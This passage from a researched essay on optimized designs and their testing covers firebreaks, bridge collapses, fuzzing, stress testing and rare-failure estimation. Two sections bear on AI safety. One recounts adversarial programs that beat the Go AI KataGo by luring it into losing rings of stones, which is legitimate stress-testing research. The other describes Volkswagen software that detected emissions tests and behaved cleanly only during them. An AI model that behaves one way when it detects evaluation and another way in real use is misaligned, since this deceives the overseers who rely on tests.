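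| Plan | Western blocks | Eastern blocks | Average loss if 1% of fires start in the east | Average loss if 50% do | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | 6 | 6 | 8.3 ha | 8.3 ha | 8.3 ha |
| Lowest average loss | 11 | 1 | 5.0 ha | 27.3 ha | 50 ha |
| Lowest average squared loss | 10 | 2 | 5.2 ha | 15.0 ha | 25 ha |

The plan with the lowest average loss leaves the whole eastern half undivided. There is a 37% chance that the first hundred fires all start in the west, in which case no recorded fire will burn more than 4.5 hectares. If the pattern of fires changes, this plan can lose more than three times as much as equal blocks, but it remains better until more than 8.3% of fires start in the east, over eight times the expected share.

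Squaring the losses gives large fires more weight and makes the designer risk-averse. In this example it halves the largest fire and adds only 0.2 hectares to the average loss. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model mathematically and also found that adding risk aversion made disastrously large fires much rarer and eliminated the power law. The fat tail therefore comes from minimizing average loss, and a designer can choose a different objective.

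Other critics question how widely the theory applies. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) objects that the theory assumes a single designer for the whole system. It instead models many self-interested players who each optimize their own part, which seems closer to an electricity grid with many owners. A power law is also weak evidence for the theory, because a competing theory, *self-organized criticality*, predicts power laws without a designer. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that highly optimized systems may have some other heavy-tailed distribution, depending on what the designer optimizes. The forest model still gives engineers a reason to look for large losses where a design assumes disturbances are rare.

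### Longer and lighter bridges

Engineers working without computers can also use up safety margins over several generations. In his 1977 thesis, Paul Sibly studied collapses of large metal bridges. American Scientist quotes him as being concerned with failures due to "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations." He found that the collapses followed a period in which engineers made a type of bridge longer or more slender, trusted their analysis more, or reduced the factor of safety, and usually did several of these at once. There were typically warning signs, but engineers seldom paid them much attention.

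An effect that is negligible in early structures can destroy later, larger ones. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. If that stress uses 2% of a small structure's strength, it uses 20% when every dimension is ten times as large, and at fifty times the structure would collapse under its own weight. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, notes that Galileo described large ships and obelisks that broke up after their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller, successful ones.

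The tradition can also change too quickly for experience to accumulate. Many designers adopted steel box girders for bridges during the 1960s, as Firth describes in *Learning from history*. Two such bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, killing four people at Milford Haven in Wales and 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne.

Sibly and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart. Discover lists the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows (a slender suspension bridge destroyed by wind) in 1940, and the West Gate in 1970, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. In *The 30-year failure cycle*, Brady asks whether this could be a coincidence.

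If these five were the only major collapses, and they had happened at random times with the same average gap, the chance of all four gaps being between 28 and 33 years would be well under 1 in 10,000. But there were many other collapses to choose from. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River fell in 1967 and killed 46 people, and including it would split the last gap into 27 years and 3 years. Sibly had a reason to leave it out, since he was studying extrapolated designs, but anyone who decides afterwards which collapses belong in that class already knows the dates.

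Broader counts of bridge failures also depend on record-keeping and floods. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which New York has many entries, probably because the state ran the database and recorded its own failures more diligently. The number of failures also jumped in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded.

A forecast tests the pattern better than a list of past cases does. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports that Henry Petroski, an engineer who popularized the pattern, predicted a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge around 2000. In 2004, American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* instead presented footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. When a steel truss bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". A range of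 seven years either side of the predicted date covers 15 of every 30 years, so a collapse at a random time would have an even chance of falling within it.

The thirty-year interval therefore doesn't reliably predict when the next bridge will fail. Sibly's account of how bridges fail doesn't depend on that interval, and a wider range of cases gives the account some support. *Failed Bridges* (2010), The Happy Pontist's review of Scheer's book on bridge failures, quotes Scheer's finding that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures. Some came from gross rashness, and others from possibilities the engineers never considered in their calculations.

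### Checking a finished design

The check can begin with a list of the active constraints. For each one, the engineers need to know how much the constrained quantity varies in production and use, and should express the remaining slack in standard deviations. A constraint on an average, like the one for the bracket, needs extra attention because an optimizer can satisfy it exactly and still leave half the products too weak. Constraints with little slack belong on the list too, since a bracket with a margin of one standard deviation still breaks 16% of the time.

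Many optimization programs also report a *multiplier* for each active constraint, which is the rate at which the score would improve if the engineers relaxed the constraint. The score would worsen at roughly the same rate if they tightened the constraint to restore a small margin. For the bracket, each extra kilonewton of average strength adds 10% to the mass, so a margin of 1.5 kN adds 15%. If the multiplier is small, the optimizer gained little by using up the margin, and the engineers can restore it with little loss in score.

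The next step is to change each input slightly and recalculate, without letting the optimizer adjust the design. The changes should be as large as the real uncertainty in the data and in manufacturing. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter, but small errors can add up. For a linear constraint, adding up the sizes of the separate effects gives the worst combined effect, which is how errors of 0.1% in PILOT4 come to 104.9. For other constraints, the engineers can change all the inputs at once, at random. By the rule of three, about 300 random trials have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the combinations.

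Percentage changes miss any input that the model sets to zero. The stray load on the truss and the bow in the column's bars were both zero in the original calculations, so increasing them by 1% leaves them at zero. The engineers have to add a small sideways force or a slight bend instead. For thin structures, a natural choice is to add small imperfections shaped like each kind of buckling, separately and together, because the interaction between the kinds of buckling causes the damage.

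To find the margins that nobody wrote down, engineers have to compare the new design with earlier ones that worked. They calculate the same quantities for both, including those that no requirement covers, such as stiffness in unloaded directions and the ratio between the lowest two buckling loads. In the truss column, that ratio falls from 1.56 to 1 as the optimizer raises the calculated strength from 0.80 to 1.00. On paper, both designs meet a requirement to carry 0.7, so only the comparison reveals the change.

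Some inherited margins come from a material or a method of construction. AISC mentions the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of which broke up in situations that would not have threatened riveted ships. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can run into the next plate. Nobody had needed to specify that a hull must stop cracks, because riveted seams usually did so.

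For each quantity that has moved outside the range of the earlier designs, the engineers can test whether the change matters or add a requirement that keeps the quantity within that range. If they add a requirement and rerun the optimizer, the new design will probably lie exactly on the limit, so the limit needs its own margin. The optimizer may also recover the lost performance by using up another margin that nobody has measured, so the engineers need to repeat the comparison after every run.

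## Searching for conditions that make the design fail

Comparing a design with its predecessors shows which margins have shrunk, but not whether some operating condition uses up the remaining margin. Random sampling from the operational profile is a slow way to find such a condition, because a rare one may not come up even once in millions of tests. Testers can find failures much sooner by choosing conditions where they expect trouble, but these tests aren't a fair sample of real use, so the number of passes no longer gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

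### Testing at the extremes

The simplest condition to test is the harshest one the design must withstand. *Dealing with Extreme Requirement Values* (Haselsteiner, Thoben and Blessing, 2023) compares how engineers choose these conditions for school chairs and offshore wind turbines. A chair that suits children 120 and 160 cm tall should also suit one of 140 cm, and a turbine that withstands 10-metre waves should also withstand 2-metre waves, so one or two tests can cover the whole range.

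This reasoning requires performance to be *monotonic*, which means that making any one condition harsher, with the others held fixed, never improves performance. If a design passes at the corner of the range where every condition is harshest, it also passes in every milder case, because easing the conditions one at a time never turns a pass into a failure. A single test therefore covers the rest of the range, however many conditions there are. If engineers don't know which end of each range is harsher, they have to test every corner, which takes 1,024 tests for ten conditions.

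Engineers must also decide how harsh the corner should be. Pease, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics for Testing Under Adverse Conditions*, prove that, under specific conditions, setting every input to an adverse level produces a similarly adverse result. For example, setting normally distributed inputs to at least their 95th percentiles gives a result at the 95th percentile. The result can be more extreme than that. If four independent, equally variable loads add up, and each is at its 95th percentile, only about 1 real case in 2,000 will have a larger total.

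The corner gives much less protection if any one condition can cause a failure by itself. With 13 independent conditions, each beyond its limit 5% of the time, at least one is beyond its limit 49% of the time. Haselsteiner and colleagues describe a similar problem with body measurements. In one study that set limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of 13 measurements, only 47% of the population fell within all the limits. Another study combined five measurements and covered 67% of people instead of the intended 90%. The remedy is to estimate how the conditions vary together and draw a boundary that excludes a chosen share of the combinations.

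Some designs are not monotonic because they switch between modes of operation. An offshore turbine typically shuts down once the wind exceeds 25 metres per second, turning its blades to reduce the load. A test at 50 metres per second therefore reveals little about how the turbine runs at 24. Engineers need to test the extremes of each mode and the change from one to the other.

Performance that rose or fell steadily across a range of conditions in earlier designs may no longer do so after optimization. When Drela's program minimized a wing's drag at the two ends of a range of lift, the drag was higher in between. A tester who checked only the two ends would have seen only the wing's best performance. Sweeping each condition through its range, and repeating the sweep with the other conditions at several settings, is a better check than relying on experience with older designs.

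### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Haselsteiner and colleagues warn that testing a structure only at the extremes can miss resonance at one particular wind speed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the best-known case of a moderate wind destroying a large structure, although simple resonance was probably not the cause.

Washington State opened the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge on 1 July 1940. Its main span of 853 metres was the third longest in the world, but it had only two lanes, so the deck was just 12 metres wide. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had planned to stiffen the deck with open trusses 7.6 metres deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced them with cheaper solid girders 2.4 metres deep. He had helped develop a theory that the main cables of a long bridge carry much of the sideways wind load, which justified a lighter deck. The designers allowed for a steady sideways pressure of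 about 50 pounds per square foot, roughly that of a 100-mile-an-hour wind.

The deck began to heave during construction. Waves travelled along it even in light winds, and stronger winds did not reliably make them larger. Engineers tied the girders to 50-ton concrete blocks on the shore, but the cables soon snapped. Frederick Farquharson, at the University of Washington, tested models in a wind tunnel and suggested cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved panels to ease the airflow. The bridge fell before the state could make either change.

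On the morning of 7 November, the wind was blowing at about 42 miles an hour and the deck was moving up and down, as it often did. Shortly after ten, a band that held one of the cables at mid-span slipped. The two halves of the span then began twisting in opposite directions, 12 to 14 times a minute, tilting the roadway by as much as 45 degrees. About an hour later, the middle of the span broke up and fell into the water.

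Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so this wind put less than a fifth of the pressure assumed in the design on the bridge. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, who investigated the collapse for the federal government, concluded in 1941 that the bridge could safely carry the static loads engineers usually considered, and they blamed its extraordinary flexibility for the failure.

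Billah and Scanlan argued in 1991 that the collapse came from a self-excited motion, now usually called *flutter*, and not from resonance, as many textbooks say. In resonance, regular pushes from the wind match a structure's natural rhythm. At that wind speed, eddies would have pushed the deck about once a second, but it was twisting about once every five seconds. In flutter, the twisting deck changes the airflow around it, and the altered airflow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving. Above a critical wind speed, this adds more energy in each cycle than the structure can absorb, so the motion grows even in a steady wind. If each twist were 2% larger than the last, at 12 a minute, the twisting would double in size about every three minutes.

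The up-and-down waves did not always grow as wind speed increased. But flutter generally gets worse above the critical speed, so testing an accurate model in a 100-mile-an-hour wind should have revealed it. The designers had considered the extreme wind only as a steady push, and a static calculation leaves out twisting motion at every wind speed. Before relying on an extreme-case test, engineers therefore need to check whether it reproduces the real condition or only one of its effects. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 10 metres deep, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel.

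### Combinations of conditions

Many products have settings with no obvious order of harshness, such as software options and switches. A failure may occur only when two or three of them are set in a particular combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a device with 34 on-off switches. The switches can be set in 2^34, or about 1.7 × 10^10, ways, but 33 tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 for any four.

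This small number of tests is enough because each one covers many combinations. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches, and each group of three has eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 combinations. A single test covers 5,984 of them. Choosing 33 tests at random would cover almost 99% of the combinations but miss about 580. Random testing takes about 81 tests to reduce the expected number missing to below one, while a planned set needs fewer than half as many tests and guarantees that every combination is covered.

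The method relies on failures being triggered by only a few settings at once. In a NASA application that the guide describes, a single value triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. But people wrote that software, and a search might produce a design whose failures depend on many more settings at once, as the evolved circuits depended on unexpected details of their surroundings. If a failure required one particular combination of ten switches, 85 tests could miss it, because they can include at most 85 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

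Testers first have to choose a few values for each continuous condition, such as temperature. A tester who chooses 0, 20 and 40 °C can test every combination of temperature and voltage in the plan and still miss a fault at 31 °C.

### Code coverage

For software, testers can also measure *code coverage*, the share of the program's statements or branches that at least one test executes. Low coverage is a useful warning, because no test can expose a fault in code that never runs. High coverage is weaker evidence that the program works, because a statement can run correctly in one test and still fail on other inputs. For example, a test with b = 5 and c = 3 covers a statement that divides by b − c, but the program fails there only when b equals c.

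In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how well coverage predicts the number of faults that tests find. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests from the existing tests of five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They then introduced faults by making small changes to the code and counted how many each set detected. Sets with more coverage found more faults, but mostly because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was only low to moderate. Stricter definitions of coverage did not predict the results better.

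*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that automated testing tools find more bugs as they reach more of the code, which seems to conflict with Inozemtseva and Holmes's result. But coverage and the number of bugs found both increase as a tool tries more inputs, and Inozemtseva and Holmes removed that effect by comparing test sets of equal size. Their experiment is limited by its use of artificial faults, because real ones may be harder or easier to detect.

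### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other obvious errors. Modern fuzzers such as AFL and LibFuzzer use code coverage as a guide. They keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and change it further. This resembles the evolutionary search that designed Thompson's circuit, but the goal is to find failures. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had used more than 25,000 machines to find about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

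Böhme and Falk studied how the number of discoveries grows with computing power, using nearly 300 programs and more than four years of processor time. They simulated larger and larger groups of machines by recording when each discovery happened and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if the fuzzer had worked that many times faster. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so their results are optimistic.

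With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. In a hypothetical example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find another five.

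To see why, suppose one fault appears once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then exposes about one more fault, however many inputs the fuzzer has already tried. Fault rates in Adams's data on IBM systems varied similarly widely, and many faults were so rare that each would take thousands of years to appear. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, many may remain. They are probably hard for that fuzzer to reach, but a different fuzzer, or a person who understands the program, may find some quickly.

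Allocating fuzzing effort better can reduce the number of sessions needed to find each vulnerability. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulates several strategies for deciding where to spend additional sessions. One baseline used 35,925 sessions to find 209 vulnerabilities, or about 172 per vulnerability. The most efficient strategy needed about 92, roughly half as many. But under Böhme and Falk's law, halving the resources needed for each input helps only about as much as doubling the number of machines.

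### Searching for a likely failure

In a simulation of moving vehicles, finding a failure can be too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no controller could avoid. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They defined a *near mid-air collision* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled the pilots' random manoeuvres over up to 50 steps. Each simulated encounter was scored by adding the logarithms of the manoeuvres' probabilities. The score then gained a reward if there was a near-collision, or lost the smallest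 distance between the aircraft if there was none. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so among sequences that ended in a near-collision, the score favoured the most likely. The distance term guided the search towards near-collisions before it had found any.

A search of 100 starting situations found a near-collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so one aircraft began climbing from below the other. In others, a pilot initially manoeuvred against the advice or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. The developers could use these scenarios to consider specific weaknesses, although preventing the rarest near-collisions would have meant more unnecessary alerts.

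The search deliberately steered each encounter towards a near-collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had an estimated near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. Lee and colleagues point out that the search may have missed near-collisions in the other 82 situations, so those were not necessarily safe.

Testers can also use the method to run two systems side by side and look for events in which only one fails. This suits optimized designs because a tester can look directly for conditions that the old design handles and the new one doesn't. The comparison will not reveal weaknesses that both designs share.

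### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

After finding a failure, engineers usually want to know how probable it is. In plain random simulation, the relative error of an estimated probability p after n runs is about

1/√(np)

For a p of 10^-6 and an error of 10%, n is 10^8. At one second per run, that takes more than three years.

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The calculation for a probability of 10^-6 could go as follows.

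1. Draw 1,000 conditions from the operational profile, run them all, and keep the 100 that came closest to failure.
2. Make small random changes to those 100, accepting only conditions at least as close to failure as the worst of them, until there are again 1,000. The acceptance rule also keeps the conditions in the proportions they would have in real use.
3. Keep the closest 100 of the new set and repeat.

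Each round reaches conditions ten times rarer than the last. If a tenth of the sixth set fails, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1^6, or 10^-6. The first set takes 1,000 runs and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500.

This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because 5,500 runs give a larger error than 10%. Even if all the runs were independent, the errors of the six rounds would combine to about 23%, and runs made by changing earlier ones are not independent. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least 30,000 runs. That is still thousands of times fewer than plain simulation needs, and a rough estimate is often enough.

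The more serious problem is a failing region that gives no warning. Suppose a structure fails under very high loads, with a probability of 10^-6, and also in one narrow range of wind frequencies, with a probability of 10^-5, but looks safe just outside that range. The simulation will keep the conditions with high loads and follow them to the first region. Its 5,500 runs have only about a 5% chance of landing in the second region by chance, so it will probably report 10^-6 when the true probability is 11 times as high. Repeating the calculation is likely to give the same wrong answer, and the agreement may look reassuring. If 5,500 runs of plain simulation all passed, they would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,800 on the failure probability, but that limit would account for both regions.

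In *importance sampling*, another approach, the tester runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and weights each result to correct for this. If a condition is 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, a failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* to check whether a vehicle or drone stays safe when it starts within a given range of conditions. For a wider audience, DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method as finding the failures, targeting them and then certifying the result.

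A statistical model first learns from trial runs where the boundary between safety and failure seems to lie, and picks further runs near that boundary. Some runs are at random places, in case the model has overlooked something. The tester then draws a share α of the final tests from the suspected failing region and the rest from the normal operating distribution. This mixture limits the weight of any one failure to 1/(1 − α). After N tests, an upper limit on the failure probability, at 95% confidence, is

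average weighted failure + √(7.4V/N) + 8.6/((1 − α)(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In one trial, the starting range came from a simple model of adaptive cruise control that assumed cars could brake at 8 metres per second squared. Dietrich and colleagues tested it with braking of only 3. As they added tests, the new limit approached the true failure probability faster than the limit from plain sampling.

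The last term of the formula shows when this advantage is useful. In the table below, a design fails in 1 case in 1,000, and the tester has identified the failing region perfectly and draws half the tests from it. The limits are for a typical result.

| Tests | Upper limit, plain sampling | Upper limit, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.70 in 1,000 | 2.75 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.18 in 1,000 | 1.18 in 1,000 |
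| 1,000,000 | 1.05 in 1,000 | 1.02 in 1,000 |

With 10,000 tests, importance sampling estimates the failure rate to within about 1%, but its guaranteed limit is worse than that of plain sampling. This is because the guarantee must allow for failures outside the suspected region, which only tests from the normal distribution can find. If no failures occur, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 17,200 tests with this formula, compared with 2,995 for plain sampling under the rule of three. Targeting dangerous conditions therefore makes it possible to measure a known kind of failure with few tests, but ruling out unknown kinds still takes many.

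### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers an unusually clear test of whether strong ordinary performance limits how badly a system can fail. KataGo, a program trained by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's internal settings.

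The successful strategy is to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more positions, or *visits*, before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
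| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and with 10 million it can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

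KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions like these. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version that used 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was a later version of KataGo with more of this training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

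| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Win rate of a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks used rings of stones. The defences stopped the attacks they were trained on and made new ones harder to find. Another new attack on the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Such training is one example of engineers feeding the failures they find back to the optimizer.

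Before these attacks, KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and many people had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Self-play also searches for weaknesses, but both sides had the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play training is a likely cause, since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Testers therefore have a reason to look for failures with a different method from the one that produced the design.

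The win rates don't measure how likely failure is in ordinary use, because ordinary opponents rarely build such a ring. Similarly, the weather a bridge faces isn't chosen to exploit its weak point. But if people have reason to attack a product, they can trigger its worst case repeatedly once someone discovers it, and its record with typical users is then a poor guide to how it will perform.

### What a search cannot find

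All these methods depend on the simulator or test rig. Lee and colleagues simulated aircraft with perfect sensors, so their search could not find near-collisions caused by sensor noise. Their simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots before ACAS X gives advice, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even less likely than it calculated. DNV states that its probability limits hold only if the simulator and the assumed operating distribution are close enough to reality.

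A search also depends on the rule for what counts as a failure. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss a program that runs normally but returns the wrong answer. A rule can also count something as a failure that people would not. Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules in use, a few stray stones cancelled KataGo's points for a large territory, although human players would normally have treated those stones as captured. A search for failures is itself an optimization, so it can exploit flaws in its score just as a search for good designs can.

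Engineers can check some of this by planting known faults in the simulated design to see whether the search finds them, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes did with program code. They can also reproduce past accidents in the simulator. If a model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge stays still in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, it is missing something important, and searching every wind speed in that model would not reveal the omission. When the search reports a failure, engineers can try to repeat it on real equipment, if that is safe, to learn whether the fault lies in the design or in the simulator.

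## Keeping the tests separate from what is optimized

When engineers find a condition in which a design fails, they usually add it to their tests and optimize again. The next design will probably pass in that condition, but the pass is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because the engineers have now optimized for it directly. Any test becomes somewhat less useful for judging designs once engineers use it to improve them, so they need some measurements that have not guided either the optimizer or the people who run it.

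### What a second measure can show

Because of the optimizer's curse, the winner of a search usually scores higher on the test than its true performance warrants. A second test whose errors are independent of the first's gives the right result on average, because the search had no influence on the second test's errors. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much the first score was inflated.

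In the earlier example, the best of a million candidates measured about 74.3, but its true score was about 58.8. A second test with independent errors would give about 58.8 on average. If the second test's errors were equally large but had a correlation of 0.5 with the first test's errors, it would give about 66.5 on average, which is still too high by half the original error. Repeating the first test corrects only for the part of the error that changes from one trial to the next.

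Engineers learn more from the second measure if they apply it to the winning designs from searches of several sizes. If it levels off while the first score keeps rising, further search wastes effort, and if it falls, further search is making the designs worse.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared emissions from diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road. The researchers, at West Virginia University, worked under contract to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). American rules limited these cars to 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, per kilometre. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The researchers also fitted cars with portable instruments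 and measured their emissions on Californian roads.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official schedule | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km |
| Road, as a multiple of the limit | 15 to 35 | 5 to 20 |
| Road, in grams per kilometre | about 0.65 to 1.5 | about 0.2 to 0.9 |

Error in the portable instrument could not account for the difference. When the researchers ran the instrument beside the laboratory equipment on car B, it read 0.015 g/km and the laboratory equipment read 0.018. The road tests also began with warm engines, while the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are highest. Compliance was possible in ordinary driving, since a third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes, although it exceeded the limit about tenfold on a hilly one.

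A harsher laboratory test would have helped much less than road testing did. On one such test, US06, car A exceeded the limit by about 58%, while car B's emissions were about 97% below it. Both figures are for runs in which the exhaust filter was not cleaning itself. Anyone who used US06 as a second measure for car B would have become more confident in car B.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. About 590,000 vehicles in the US from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

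A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says he would not be surprised by a three- or fourfold difference, averaged over a trip. ICCT (2017) reports that light-duty diesel vehicles that met the limits in the laboratory emitted, on average, 2.3 times the limit in the real world. The Volkswagens stood out because their gap was much larger, with Car A emitting roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the official test.

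A poorly chosen road test could also have missed the problem. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. But it was below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed, so a tester who drove only on those stretches would have passed it.

### A crash test on one side of the car

Designs can fit a test too closely without any deception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has rated cars since 1995 in a crash where 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every vehicle earned the top rating, "good", so the test no longer distinguished between them. But IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with that rating involved a narrower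 part of the front.

In 2012 IIHS therefore introduced the small-overlap test. Only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, so the impact bypasses most of the structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes. At first about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Manufacturers strengthened the passenger compartment, extended some bumpers and lengthened the side airbags. By 2016, thirteen of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

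For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the driver's-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver's-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
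| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed the RAV4's structure in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the door hinge pillar tore off. Only these two vehicles looked asymmetrical with their bumper covers removed. The Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides, so an inspection would not have revealed that they were weaker on the passenger's side. The barrier still pushed their structures in much further on that side, probably because their makers had used thicker or different material on the driver's side.

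Some of the difference has causes other than designing for the test. Brackets for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side of any car, and results vary between crashes, which IIHS thinks could account for the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V. The vehicles were also chosen because they had done well on one side, so somewhat worse results on the other were likely, but none of these causes plausibly explains a difference of 13 inches.

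When IIHS ran its older test, the 40% crash, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Makers had a reason to strengthen both sides for that test, because many models are sold worldwide and countries that drive on the left run it on the other side of the car. They had no such reason for the small-overlap test, which only IIHS ran.

IIHS added the passenger's side to its ratings in 2017. Its *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten cars in the first group were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, and that the main weakness had moved from the structure to the airbags. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

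The work that manufacturers did for the original test also helped in real crashes. Using U.S. crash records from 2012 to 2020, IIHS found that drivers of vehicles with a good driver's-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor rating, and those in vehicles with an acceptable rating were 11% less likely. The records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the benefit in those is probably larger. Optimizing for a test can therefore bring real improvement in what the test measures and still leave an untested side weak.

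### A curve of real performance against search

Car makers cannot build thousands of versions of a car to see how real safety changes as they optimize the design further, but researchers can come close to running this kind of experiment on language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. They optimize the language model for that score, which is a proxy for what people want.

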